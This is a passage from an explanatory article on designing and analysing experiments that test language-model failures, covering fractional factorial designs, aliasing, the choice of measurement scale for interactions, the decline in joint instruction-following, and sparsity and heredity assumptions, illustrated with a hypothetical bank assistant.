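The other four rows satisfy I = LFP, and their contrast for Portuguese measures L + FP, which is 22 points. The average of 22 and −9 is the true main effect of Portuguese, 6.5 points, and half their difference is the FP interaction, 15.5 points. NIST suggests running the other half of the design as one way to separate aliased interactions.

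An example in the handbook shows how much a half-fraction can mislead. The example has three factors and eight observations. The first factor's estimated main effect is 8.5 from all eight observations and 8 from a half-fraction of four. The second factor's estimated main effect is 1.5 from all eight but 16 from the same four, because of an interaction between the first and third factors.

When a failure needs all of its conditions at once, every subset of those conditions has an effect of the same size. The aliased interactions are then as large as the main effects, so the usual defense of fractional designs, that these interactions are probably small, does not hold. For example, if the assistant fails only when all three conditions are present, each main effect is 25 points. The half-fraction that contains the failing configuration gives an estimate of 50 points, and the other half-fraction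 gives an estimate of zero because none of its tests fail.

### Resolution

Designs with more factors can have less severe aliasing. Safari Books Online's *Design Resolution* defines the resolution of a design as the number of factors in its defining relation. Smaller fractions have several such relations, and the one with the fewest factors determines the resolution.

| Resolution | Defining relation | Aliases of main effects | Aliases of two-factor interactions |
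|---|---|---|---|
| III | I = ABC | two-factor interactions | main effects |
| IV | I = ABCD | three-factor interactions | other two-factor interactions |
| V | I = ABCDE | four-factor interactions | three-factor interactions |

*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example of a resolution IV design that uses eight runs to test how four factors affect a product's stability. The experiment can estimate all four main effects if three-factor interactions are negligible. But it can estimate the six two-factor interactions only as three sums, AB + CD, AC + BD, and AD + BC. If one of these sums is large, either interaction in it could be responsible.

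A resolution VI design is safer still, because it can estimate every two-factor interaction if interactions of four or more factors are negligible. One trial that Walwyn and colleagues review used such a design to assign 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff to 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to clinical feedback. Each three-factor interaction was aliased with another, so the analysts chose in advance which half of them to include. For the bank's twelve factors, a resolution VI design needs 256 configurations, a sixteenth of the full set.

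Every design of resolution R includes every combination of levels of any R − 1 factors. A covering array can usually do this with fewer tests, because it does not have to include each combination equally often. A tester who only wants to trigger failures can use the smaller array, but estimating the effects accurately usually requires the larger, balanced design.

### A real case of aliased effects

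In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) used a resolution V design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model. The factors were a gate on the output of the attention layers (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), a set of small expert networks of which only a few are active at a time (E), and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a different memory mechanism (H). Of the 32 combinations, Sengupta trained the 16 with I = GMSEH, each with two random seeds. The outcome was loss on unseen text, where lower is better.

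On average, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and the normalization by 0.019. The gate made almost no difference, raising the loss by an average of 0.002. But when Sengupta added the gate to a model with none of the other changes, it lowered the loss by 0.019 in the one seed tested. A developer who tested changes one at a time would probably have kept the gate.

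The interactions were smaller, but six of the ten two-factor contrasts exceeded the margin that Sengupta calculated for random variation. One of these, between the gate and Muon, was +0.0108 with the first seed and +0.0124 with the second, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the design cannot separate it from its alias, the three-factor interaction SEH. The gate and Muon may reduce each other's benefit, or the normalization, experts and hybrid may interact as a group. Even a contrast near zero could hide two large effects of opposite sign. The second seed gave a better estimate of random variation but could not separate aliased effects, because it repeated the same 16 combinations.

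The missing combinations also limit the practical advice. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. The gate contributed nothing on average, so removing it would be a natural next step, but Sengupta did not train the model with only the other four changes.

The repeated runs did correct another error, an overestimate of the noise. With one seed, there are as many coefficients as models, so no data are left over to estimate the noise. Sengupta first estimated it from the spread of the effects, which assumes that most effects are zero (sparsity). That estimate was about six times as large as the one from the repeated runs, and only the three largest main effects stood out.

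### Random assignment of levels

In prompt experiments, a program can assemble the text, so testing a new configuration takes little more effort than repeating an old one. The tester can therefore choose the level of every factor at random for each test. Shyamal and colleagues study this approach, which biologists use when they give each cell in a dish a random mixture of genetic changes. They prove that including each treatment with probability one half is very close to optimal for estimating a model with interactions up to any chosen order. The tester doesn't need to know that order before running the experiment.

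Random assignment leaves effects slightly correlated by chance instead of exactly aliased. The correlation between two effects of two-level factors is typically about 1/√n after n tests, or 0.25 with 16 tests and 0.01 with 10,000. An interaction that the analyst leaves out of the model then mostly adds noise, instead of being added in full to the estimate of one other effect. With only a few dozen tests, a planned fraction is usually better because its main effects are exactly orthogonal.

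The number of unknowns still grows quickly with interaction order. Twelve two-level factors have 12 main effects, 66 two-factor interactions, 220 three-factor interactions and 495 four-factor interactions. For p factors and interactions up to order k, Shyamal and colleagues show that a number of observations proportional to k × p³ᵏ × ln p is enough for an accurate estimate. For the bank's twelve factors, each additional order multiplies the required number of observations by more than 1,700. This is a worst-case guarantee, and an actual experiment may need far fewer.

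A computer can also choose a fraction that suits factors with different numbers of levels. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) planned 242 configurations of a system that retrieves documents before answering, and ran 167 of them. The design kept every correlation between a two-factor and a three-factor interaction at or below 0.30, so a three-factor interaction could still shift the estimate for a pair by as much as roughly 30% of the three-factor interaction's size. The results did not confirm the researchers' prediction that two-factor interactions would explain at least 20% of the variance in how faithful the answers were to the documents.

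### Limiting how many prompt components are active

Including each factor with probability one half is awkward when the factors are optional instructions. With 15 of them, the average prompt would contain seven or eight, and models can handle long lists of instructions poorly. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) constructs designs in which every test has the same number of active components (here, instructions). The aim is to include each component equally often, and each pair of components together equally often.

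They tested it with 15 instructions for solving school math problems, such as "Think through this step by step". Each prompt combined three instructions, which gives 455 possible prompts, and each design used 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, answered the same 200 problems with every prompt. The researchers tuned three of their designs using a pilot test of each instruction alone, and compared them with six alternatives, including a random selection of prompts.

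In all three tuned designs, two instructions had large negative estimated effects: one to define variables and set up equations, and one to organize the information in a table. Two of the three designs also identified step-by-step thinking and solving each part separately as helpful. In the third, no effect was statistically significant when the analysis included all 15 components.

Xie and colleagues then used each design's estimates to build two prompts, one from the three instructions estimated to be best and one from the three estimated to be worst, and tested both on new problems. The model solved about 83% of the problems without any instructions. For eight of the nine designs, the "worst" prompt lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The "best" prompts helped very little. The largest gain was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, from one of the tuned designs. Another tuned design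 and the random selection each gained 1.1 points, with standard errors of about 1.3. Testing 21 prompts can therefore identify harmful instructions, but there is little evidence that the tuned designs find helpful ones better than a random selection does.

These designs are also poorly suited to estimating interactions. A prompt with three components contains three pairs, so 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, and at least 42 pairs never appear. Each estimated main effect may include interactions with the components that appeared alongside it. Because every prompt has three components, adding one means removing another, so the estimates only compare components with each other. Any three components occur together in only one of the 455 possible prompts, and a failure that needs four can never occur.

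## Why the measurement scale changes the answer

Suppose the bank tests two more of its factors, spelling and tone, and finds these failure rates:

| | Polite | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Clean spelling | 1% | 5% |
| Typos | 5% | 15% |

Typos and hostility each add 4 percentage points to the failure rate on their own. If the two effects were additive, the model would fail on 9% of hostile messages with typos, but it fails on 15%. An analyst who works in percentage points would report that each condition increases the other's effect.

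An analyst who uses logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, would report the opposite because the model adds effects on the log-odds scale. The odds of failure are 1 to 99 at baseline and 5 to 95 with either condition alone, so each condition multiplies the odds by 5.21. With both conditions, the odds should be 1/99 × 5.21 × 5.21 = 0.274, a failure rate of 21.5%. On this scale, 15% is less than the separate effects predict.

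| Scale on which effects add up | Predicted rate with both | Observed rate of 15% is |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the success rate | 8.8% | higher |
| Failure rate | 9% | higher |
| Log-odds | 21.5% | lower |
| Log of the failure rate | 25% | lower |

The logarithmic scales in the first and last rows combine effects by multiplying rates. Multiplying failure rates gives 1% × 5 × 5 = 25%. Multiplying success rates gives 95% × 95% / 99% = 91.2%, or 8.8% failures. An analyst who takes logs of rates can change the answer by counting successes instead of failures. On the other two scales, that switch only reverses the signs of the effects.

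### Removable interactions

Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the probability of a correct answer falls further over time in one condition than in another. The probability is only an indirect measure of how much information remains in memory, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean faster forgetting. Loftus drew four curves that could relate the probability to the amount of information. Under two of them, people forget faster in the condition with the larger drop. Under the third they forget equally fast in both conditions, and under the fourth they forget more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

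A monotone change of scale stretches or compresses the distances between values but keeps their order. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some monotone change of scale makes it disappear. Even the large interaction between JSON and urgency in the bank's first experiment is removable. The rates were 2% with neither, 4% with JSON, 6% with urgency and 30% with both. Without an interaction, the rate with both would have been 8% on the additive scale or 11.5% on the log-odds scale. Scoring the four rates 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order and removes the interaction, because JSON then adds 1, urgency adds 2, and the two together add 3.

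An analyst would need a special reason to choose that scale, because it treats the 24-point gap between 6% and 30% as equal to the 2-point gap between 2% and 4%. A removable interaction can still matter a great deal, but the analyst has to justify the scale.

A crossover interaction is different, because one factor's effect changes direction. For example, the assistant might have trouble when the user and the system prompt use different languages:

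| | English system prompt | Portuguese system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking user | 2% | 12% |
| Portuguese-speaking user | 15% | 3% |

Changing the user's language from English to Portuguese raises the failure rate in the first column and lowers it in the second. Any monotone change of scale preserves both directions, so it cannot make the two effects equal.

In a two-by-two table with four different rates, the interaction is removable if the highest and lowest rates are at opposite corners, but not if they share a row or a column. The interaction in the bank's spelling experiment is removable because 1% and 15% are at opposite corners, while the one in the language table is not, because 2% and 15% share a column. The same reasoning applies to main effects, and *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) concludes that the smallest of the three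 effects in such a table is always uninterpretable. In the language table, that is the main effect of the system prompt's language, at 1 point.

Crossovers may be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as nonremovable. The journal covers aging research, so the proportion could be quite different in experiments on language models.

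Trigger order is the same on any monotone scale, as long as the bank converts its failure limit to that scale. If the bank tolerates failure rates up to 10%, typos and hostility have a trigger order of two on every such scale, because each alone stays below the limit and both together exceed it. The choice of scale therefore affects which statistical model the bank should fit, but not which combinations its covering array has to include.

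### Floors, ceilings and logistic coefficients

Because a failure rate cannot go below 0% or above 100%, a condition that greatly increases the odds of failure may add few percentage points if the rate is already near either limit. The table shows what happens if typos and hostility each multiply the odds by 5.21, as before, with no interaction on the log-odds scale.

| Neither condition | One condition | Both conditions | Interaction in percentage points |
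|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 21.5% | +13 |
| 10% | 36.7% | 75.1% | +12 |
| 50% | 83.9% | 96.4% | −21 |
| 90% | 97.9% | 99.6% | −6 |

In the third row, adding the separate effects would give a predicted failure rate of 118%. The interaction there is negative because the second condition has little room left to raise the rate (a ceiling effect). The first row shows a floor effect. One condition adds only 4 points when the rate is near zero, but 16.5 points once the other condition has raised it.

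An interaction coefficient in a logistic regression is not an interaction in probability, as the economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton pointed out in 2003. The coefficient is zero in all four rows of the table, while the interaction in percentage points ranges from +13 to −21. The two can even have opposite signs, as in the bank's spelling experiment, where the coefficient is −0.44 and the interaction in probability is +6 points. If the regression also includes the user's language, a single coefficient for typos with hostility can imply different interactions in percentage points for English and Portuguese speakers. To find them, the analyst has to convert the regression's predictions into probabilities for each configuration.

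Floor effects make failures that seem to need two conditions especially hard to interpret. Suppose the assistant fails 20% of the time when both conditions are present and never otherwise. No monotone scale can remove this interaction, because the other three rates are equal on any scale, and without an interaction the fourth would have to equal them. But Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable" because it depends on exact equality, which a nonsignificant test does not establish.

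For example, the true failure rates could be 0.01% with neither condition, 0.5% with either one alone and 20% with both. These rates have almost no interaction on the log-odds scale. But if the bank ran each configuration 100 times, it would have about a 36% chance of seeing no failures in the three configurations without both conditions. The failure would then appear to require both.

### Prompts with several instructions

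The choice of scale also matters when each factor is an instruction that the prompt may include, and the assistant fails if it breaks any of them. Suppose the bank adds ten formatting rules, and the assistant follows each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It follows all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The failure rate rises from 5% with one rule to about 40% with ten, although no rule makes another harder to follow. The log of the overall success rate is the sum of the logs of the success rates for each rule, so the rules don't interact on the log scale.

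On the probability scale, the same assistant has interactions of every order. If each rule fails independently with probability f, the failure rate for three rules is 3f − 3f² + f³. Measured from the baseline, each pair has an interaction of −f² and the triple has one of +f³. These interactions are negligible if f is 5%. If f is 50%, they are −25 and +12.5 percentage points, and an analyst could easily mistake them for a complicated dependence between the rules.

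Researchers at the University of Tokyo and elsewhere called the decline in joint success the "curse of instructions". In a Japanese conference paper, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on combinations of three compatible instructions. It followed all three 61.9% of the time. Multiplying the success rates for each instruction alone gave a prediction of 65.2%, and using success rates from other three-instruction prompts gave 60.9%.

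Both predictions are close, but the group's later paper, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), shows that they diverge as the number of instructions grows. For writing tasks, the average errors across six models were:

| Success rates multiplied | Five instructions | Ten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Each instruction alone | 21 points | 34 points |
| Each instruction together with the others | 4 points | 2 points |

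The small errors in the second row suggest that once all the instructions are in the prompt, whether a model breaks one has little to do with whether it breaks another. But the instructions still interact, because the rates measured for each instruction alone do not predict the joint rate. Models follow an instruction less often when it comes with others. In the paper's programming tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, and 2% of the time when there were five more.

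Some of this decline comes from conflicts between particular instructions. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 instructions and compared each pair's joint success rate with the product of the separate rates. Fifteen pairs were impossible to satisfy together, such as valid JSON with markdown headers. Of the 216 satisfiable pairs, about 12% failed significantly more often than the product predicts, although the confidence interval printed for this figure, 4.6–11.6%, does not contain it. One model, for instance, never wrote both exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions when asked for both.

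Models also make more errors as the number of instructions grows, even if the instructions cannot conflict. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing individual words in meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, and a smaller share with more rules. At 95% accuracy, if errors were independent, it would have a 15% chance of applying 37 rules once each without a mistake.

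### When failures occur together

The product rule can also predict too low a success rate. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested the rule on 14 models by raising each model's success rate on single constraints to the power k to predict its success rate on k constraints. Every model did better than predicted, by an average of 3 points for two constraints and 6 points for three. The paper attributes the difference to hard tasks, in which a model is likely to break several constraints at once.

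The same effect complicates the largest of these experiments. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints. With eight constraints, models satisfied each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Within each model, the correlation between failures on pairs of constraints averaged only 0.067, so Vasileva concluded that the probability of satisfying all the constraints is approximately the product of the probabilities of satisfying each one.

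If a model satisfied each of eight constraints independently 41% of the time, it would satisfy all eight in 0.41⁸, or 0.08%, of cases, about a seventieth of the observed 5.7%. Averaging over models and prompts can produce such a gap even if failures are independent within each prompt. Suppose a model satisfies each constraint 80% of the time in half of the prompts and 2% of the time in the other half. The average is 41%, but the model satisfies all eight in 8.4% of cases, nearly all of them in the easier half. Anyone who applies the product rule should therefore use rates for one model and for prompts of similar difficulty.

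Success on one step can also make the next step easier. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of AI agents had to agree on a way of communicating before they could cut the right wires. They succeeded 79% of the time when the task required one cut and 52% when it required five. If the cuts were independent, the five-cut success rate would be 31%. The teams probably did better because they could reuse the protocol from the first cut.

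Even if the bank does not know how failures depend on each other, it can put bounds on the joint failure rate, which is how often the assistant fails to follow at least one rule. This rate is at least the highest individual failure rate and at most the sum of all of them. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) derives these bounds for retrieving several facts from a prompt, and the same reasoning applies to instructions. If ten rules each fail 5% of the time when all ten are in the prompt, the assistant follows all of them between 50% and 95% of the time. To guarantee a joint failure rate of at most 5%, the bank could require each rule to fail no more than 0.5% of the time.

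Success rates go out of date quickly. A company that repeated a 2025 test with hundreds of keyword instructions titled its report *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. If a similar improvement reduced the failure rate for each of the bank's ten rules from 5% to 0.5%, the product rule would predict joint success of 95% instead of 60%. An analyst who compared the two models in percentage points would find much smaller interactions between instructions in the newer one, even though neither model has any on the log-success scale.

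### Choosing and reporting a scale

Percentage points are better for counting harm. If 10,000 customers send hostile messages with typos, a failure rate of 15% means 1,500 failures, 600 more than if the separate effects simply added up. The failure rate itself also determines how many test runs the bank needs before it is likely to see a failure. The epidemiologists' test for outcomes that need both exposures also uses percentage points.

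Loftus's objection is weaker here than in psychology. A memory researcher uses the probability of a correct answer to learn about memory, whereas the bank cares about the failure rate itself. The objection does apply if the bank wants to infer how the model works internally.

Log-odds are more useful for comparing effects across models or situations with different base rates. If urgency raises the failure rate from 1% to 5% in one model and from 20% to 57% in another, the increases are 4 and 37 percentage points, but the odds rise about fivefold in both. A statistical model on the log-odds scale also cannot predict impossible rates, like the −8% that main effects predicted for the bank's safest configuration. The scale also suits cases in which many weak cues combine, as in Boix-Adsera and Tessler's rewritten stories.

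Log-odds can make trivial changes look important. An increase in the failure rate from 0.01% to 0.05% multiplies the odds by about five but adds only 4 failures per 10,000 conversations. Log-odds are also undefined for a configuration with no observed failures, so the analyst needs a correction or a model that shares information between configurations.

Researchers don't have to settle on one scale if they publish the failure rate and the number of runs for every configuration. Readers can then calculate the interaction on any scale and check whether it is a crossover. If a large experiment runs most configurations only once, researchers can instead publish the configuration and outcome of every run. Psychologists often leave out such details. Wagenmakers and colleagues could not find all the tests they needed for 31 of the 66 interactions they examined, and had to judge those from a graph.

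Every claim about an interaction should also name its scale. "Typos and hostility interact" is incomplete because it doesn't give other testers a specific result to check, such as a joint effect 6 percentage points above the sum of the separate effects. For prompts with several instructions, researchers should report how often the model follows each instruction alone, how often it follows each one alongside the others, and how often it follows all of them. Without the rates for each instruction alone, readers cannot tell whether the instructions interfere with each other or a longer list gives the model more chances to fail.

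## Whether effects are few, mostly low-order and nested

On any scale, the bank's twelve two-level factors have 4,095 possible effects, made up of 12 main effects and 4,083 interactions. To estimate them all, the bank would have to run all 4,096 configurations. Smaller experiments work only if most of these effects are negligible, so statisticians usually assume sparsity, hierarchy and heredity.

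Sparsity means that only a few effects are active, meaning large enough to matter. Hierarchy means that low-order effects tend to be larger and more often active than high-order effects. Heredity means that an interaction is active only if one or more of its factors have active main effects. *A Hierarchical Integrative Group LASSO (HiGLASSO) Framework for Analyzing Environmental Mixtures* (2020) defines two versions. Let βₖ and βₗ be the main effects of factors k and l, and γₖₗ their interaction. Under strong heredity, if γₖₗ ≠ 0, then βₖ ≠ 0 and βₗ ≠ 0. Under weak heredity, if γₖₗ ≠ 0, then at least one of βₖ and βₗ is nonzero.

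Heredity is also called hierarchy. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012) uses "strong hierarchy" and "weak hierarchy" for the two versions, and some research on language models also uses "hierarchical" in this sense.

### How much the assumptions save

*Bayesian Variable Selection with Related Predictors* gives formulas for the number of two-factor interactions that are still possible when i of m factors have active main effects. Strong heredity leaves i(i − 1)/2 pairs, and weak heredity leaves mi − i(i + 1)/2. If four of the bank's 12 factors have active main effects, strong heredity leaves 6 of the 66 pairs and weak heredity leaves 38.

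| Assumption | Effects the bank still has to consider |
|---|---|
| None | 4,095 |
| No interactions above order four | 793 |
| No interactions above order two | 78 |
| No interactions above order two, weak heredity | 50 |
| No interactions above order two, strong heredity | 18 |

The last two rows include all 12 main effects, because the bank doesn't know in advance which four are active.

Sparsity reduces the number of tests needed, although every candidate effect stays on the list. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a rule of thumb from signal processing that the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of active effects, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By this rule, allowing interactions up to order four instead of two multiplies the candidates by ten but the tests by only about 1.5, if the number of active effects stays the same.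 The increase is far smaller than under the worst-case guarantee described earlier.

Some failures fit the assumptions better than others. If the assistant fails exactly when three conditions all hold, and each level appears in half of the tests, seven effects are equal in size and the other 4,088 are zero. This failure satisfies sparsity and strong heredity, but not hierarchy, because the three-factor interaction is as large as the main effects. A failure that occurs whenever the user and the system prompt use different languages violates even weak heredity, because neither factor has a main effect. A failure that requires a combination of rare levels nearly violates it too, because its main effects are tiny.

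### Evidence from physical experiments

Li, Sudarsanam and Frey tested the three assumptions in a 2006 meta-analysis of 113 sets of results from published engineering experiments. The results supported all three, but with exceptions. *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint* (2020) gives the figures for heredity, where "active" means statistically significant:

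| Main effects of the two factors | Share of their interactions that were active |
|---|---|
| Both active | 33% |
| One active | 4.5% |
| Neither active | 0.48% |

An interaction was about 70 times as likely to be active when both of its main effects were active as when neither was. Even when both were active, two thirds of the interactions were inactive.

These rates do not mean that an analyst can safely assume strong heredity. Pairs with only one active main effect have a low rate, but there can be many of them. If the bank's factors followed the same rates, the consequences would depend on how many main effects were active:

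| Active main effects among twelve | Expected active pairs | Share that strong heredity excludes | Share that weak heredity excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 5.0 | 34% | 2% |
| 8 | 10.7 | 14% | 0.3% |

With five active main effects, for example, 10 pairs have two active parents, 35 have one and 21 have none. The expected numbers of active interactions in these groups are 3.3, 1.6 and 0.1. Strong heredity excludes the last two groups, which contain about a third of the expected active interactions. Weak heredity excludes only the last group, so it misses far fewer, but it still leaves the bank with 45 of the 66 pairs.

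The rates may not apply to language models, because they come from physical systems. They also depend on the size of the experiments, since more effects reach significance in larger experiments. Sparsity depends on which factors are tested. An engineer who already knew which factors mattered would test only those, and most of the main effects would be active. Someone testing a language model can list very many features of a prompt, so effects may look sparse just because the list is long.

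Two-level experiments also cannot reveal curved effects, such as a failure rate that peaks in medium-length conversations. In *A Meta Analysis of Response Surface Designs*, Weese, Ockuly and colleagues say the 2006 study left several questions open, including how often such effects occur.

### Interactions between words

Much of the evidence for language models comes from experiments that hide parts of a text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) treats each word or sentence of an input as a factor with two levels, present or masked. The outcome is a number the model computes, such as its score for "positive" on a movie review. In "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" interact because together they form a double negative.

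A text of 100 words has more than 75 million possible five-word interactions. According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX can find the important ones with about 20,000 runs. It deliberately aliases effects, so each set of masks produces sums of effects. If few effects are large, many of these sums contain only one large effect. SPEX then repeats the masks with certain words switched between present and masked. Each repeat reverses the sign of every interaction that contains an odd number of the switched words, so the pattern of signs over several repeats identifies the large interaction in each of those sums. The method would fail if most effects were large, so its success is evidence of sparsity.

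For movie reviews of 128 to 255 words, an average of 114 terms explained 82% of the variance in the model's score across random masks. Main effects alone explained 63%. For short texts, Kang and colleagues could also fit every interaction up to a fixed order, which gives the share of variance that each order adds:

| Highest order in the fitted model | Movie reviews of 8–15 words | Questions about 8–15 sentences |
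|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 38% |
| 2 | 96% | 63% |
| 3 | 99% | 77% |
| 4 | 100% | 84% |

The movie reviews fit the hierarchy assumption well and the questions less well, even though three sentences are enough to answer any of the questions. Some of the unexplained variance may be estimation error, but the model's output probably also depends on combinations of more than three sentences.

SPEX explained less of the variance for longer texts. It explained 63% for texts of 64 to 127 sentences, and 55% for passages of 512 to 1,023 words from another set of questions. The remaining variance could come from many small interactions or from large high-order ones. The researchers designed their search for interactions of up to about five words or sentences, so the results are weak evidence that higher orders are absent.

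The models were also small. DistilBERT, a 2019 model that classifies text but doesn't write it, scored the reviews. The three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 answered the questions.

Kang and colleagues studied a failure in a larger model, GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley was heading away from five people instead of toward them. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull a lever to switch the trolley's direction, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that an interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley" pushed the model toward the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original problem. If so, a tester could describe the cause as one factor, resemblance to a famous puzzle, even though the interaction among words has order four.

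### Whether large interactions are nested

Butler and colleagues measured nesting with a statistic called the direct subset rate. They take the k largest terms of the Walsh expansion, including the mean. An immediate subset of a term is the same set of factors with one left out. For each of the k terms, they calculate the fraction of its immediate subsets that are also among the k largest, and the rate is the average of these fractions. The mean has no subsets and counts as 1.

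In the bank's earlier table, failures depend on the languages of the user and the system prompt, and the mean failure rate is 8%. Ignoring signs, the coefficients are 5.5 points for the interaction, 1 for the user's language and 0.5 for the system prompt's language. For k = 3, the largest terms are the mean, the interaction and the user's language. The user's language scores 1 because its only immediate subset, the mean, is on the list. The interaction scores 1/2 because only one of its two main effects is on the list. The direct subset rate is (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or 83%.

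The rate was consistently above 80% in experiments with DistilBERT on movie reviews and with CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. This supports nesting, but 80% is easy to reach. The bank's example scores 83% even though the failure depends almost entirely on a crossover interaction. Main effects raise the rate because each one counts as fully nested whenever the mean is on the list.

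Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of terms whose subsets are all among the k largest. This share fell somewhat as k grew, but they still considered it strong support for nesting.

ProxySPEX relies on nesting to reduce the number of runs. It fits decision trees to the masked outputs, and a tree finds an interaction by splitting the data on one factor and then on another. The method matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and in tests that included small Llama models, it predicted outputs better than main effects alone did. But the trees performed poorly in a simulation with ten five-way interactions and no lower-order effects. A tester using this method could therefore miss failures that have no main effects.

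### Order in an AND expansion

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models, including many from the Llama and Qwen families. They masked words in multiple-choice questions and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer. Instead of a Walsh expansion, they used AND interactions, which contribute to the output only when all of their words are present. The AND interaction of a set of words S is

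I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′),

where the sum covers every subset S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the output when only the words in S′ are visible. For two words, this is the output with both, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The bank used the same calculation to find its 22-point excess for JSON with urgency.

An AND expansion uses the 0/1 coding described earlier, with 0 for a masked word. Below the highest order, its terms can look very different from those in a Walsh expansion:

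| The assistant fails if | Terms in the AND expansion | Terms in the Walsh expansion, without the mean |
|---|---|---|
| three conditions are all present | one of order three | three of order one, three of order two, one of order three |
| two languages differ | two of order one, one of order two | one of order two |

A failure that needs three conditions violates heredity in the AND expansion but satisfies it in the Walsh expansion. The opposite is true of a language mismatch. Evidence of nesting in one expansion is therefore not evidence of nesting in the other.

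Qin and colleagues calculated the interactions between words under pairs of prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. One question was which animal does not lay eggs. When the heading "Answers" became "ANSWERS", the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model also switched from the correct answer to a wrong one.

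When the answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed their sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and their rough size. Most of the large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. To compare models, the researchers divided the change in each interaction by its average absolute size under the two templates. The average score ranged from 1.27 for the most stable model to 1.75 for the least stable. An interaction that keeps its sign scores 1.27 if it grows about 4.5-fold.

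High-order interactions changed the most. The paper divides the possible orders into thirds, so in a question with twelve masked words, "high" means nine or more and "low" means up to four. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models with instruction training, and when the prompt included worked examples, though the improvement was mainly at low orders.

Part of this pattern may come from the arithmetic. Calculating a six-word AND interaction involves adding and subtracting 64 outputs. If a new template shifts each output by a small, independent amount, the interaction typically shifts eight times as much as a single output, while a one-word effect shifts only 1.4 times as much. Kang and colleagues prefer the Walsh expansion because it does not amplify small variations in this way. Qin and colleagues also extract OR interactions, which makes the expansion sparser and may reduce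 the problem. Their result is good evidence that high-order AND interactions are hard to measure reliably, but weaker evidence that models depend on unstable combinations of many words.

### Why transformers may favor low orders

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and theorists have found that transformers tend toward functions of low sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a particular input is the number of factors that would change the answer if switched alone, and average sensitivity is the average of this number over all inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) explains that a function that depends on only k factors has an average sensitivity of at most k. Parity, which is true when an odd number of the k factors are present, reaches this maximum because switching any one of them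 changes the answer.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) gives the connection to interaction order. If the two answers are coded −1 and +1, and Wₖ is the sum of the squared Walsh coefficients of order k, then

average sensitivity = Σ k × Wₖ.

High-order terms count for more in this sum, so a function with low average sensitivity cannot have much weight on them. For example, if the average sensitivity is 1, terms of order five or higher make up at most a fifth of the total weight.

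Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, connect this tendency to the loss landscape, which describes how a model's errors change with its weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a version of it for transformers with random weights. If the inputs are long enough, such a transformer always has some for which no single switch changes the answer.

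The theory predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, a function that reports the first symbol of the input, but in experiments they learned it for inputs of practical length. FIRST depends on only one symbol, so the theory can predict that a function is hard to learn even when its interaction order is low.

The theory is more seriously limited for rare failures, because average sensitivity describes typical inputs. Suppose the assistant fails only when t conditions are all present. Switching any one of them changes the outcome in the failing combination. If exactly one condition is missing, which is true of t combinations, only switching that condition changes the outcome. No single switch changes the outcome in the remaining combinations. Averaged over all 2ᵗ combinations, the sensitivity is therefore 2t/2ᵗ, which is 1 for two conditions, 0.19 for six and 0.006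 for twelve.

A failure that needs twelve conditions thus has a much lower average sensitivity than one that needs two. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) describes the same effect in a model of gene regulation in *E. coli*, where functions with many inputs had low average sensitivity because they gave the same output almost all the time. A preference for low sensitivity is a reason to doubt that a model's failures depend on the parity of many conditions, but it doesn't rule out failures that need a rare combination of conditions.

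### From masked words to deployment

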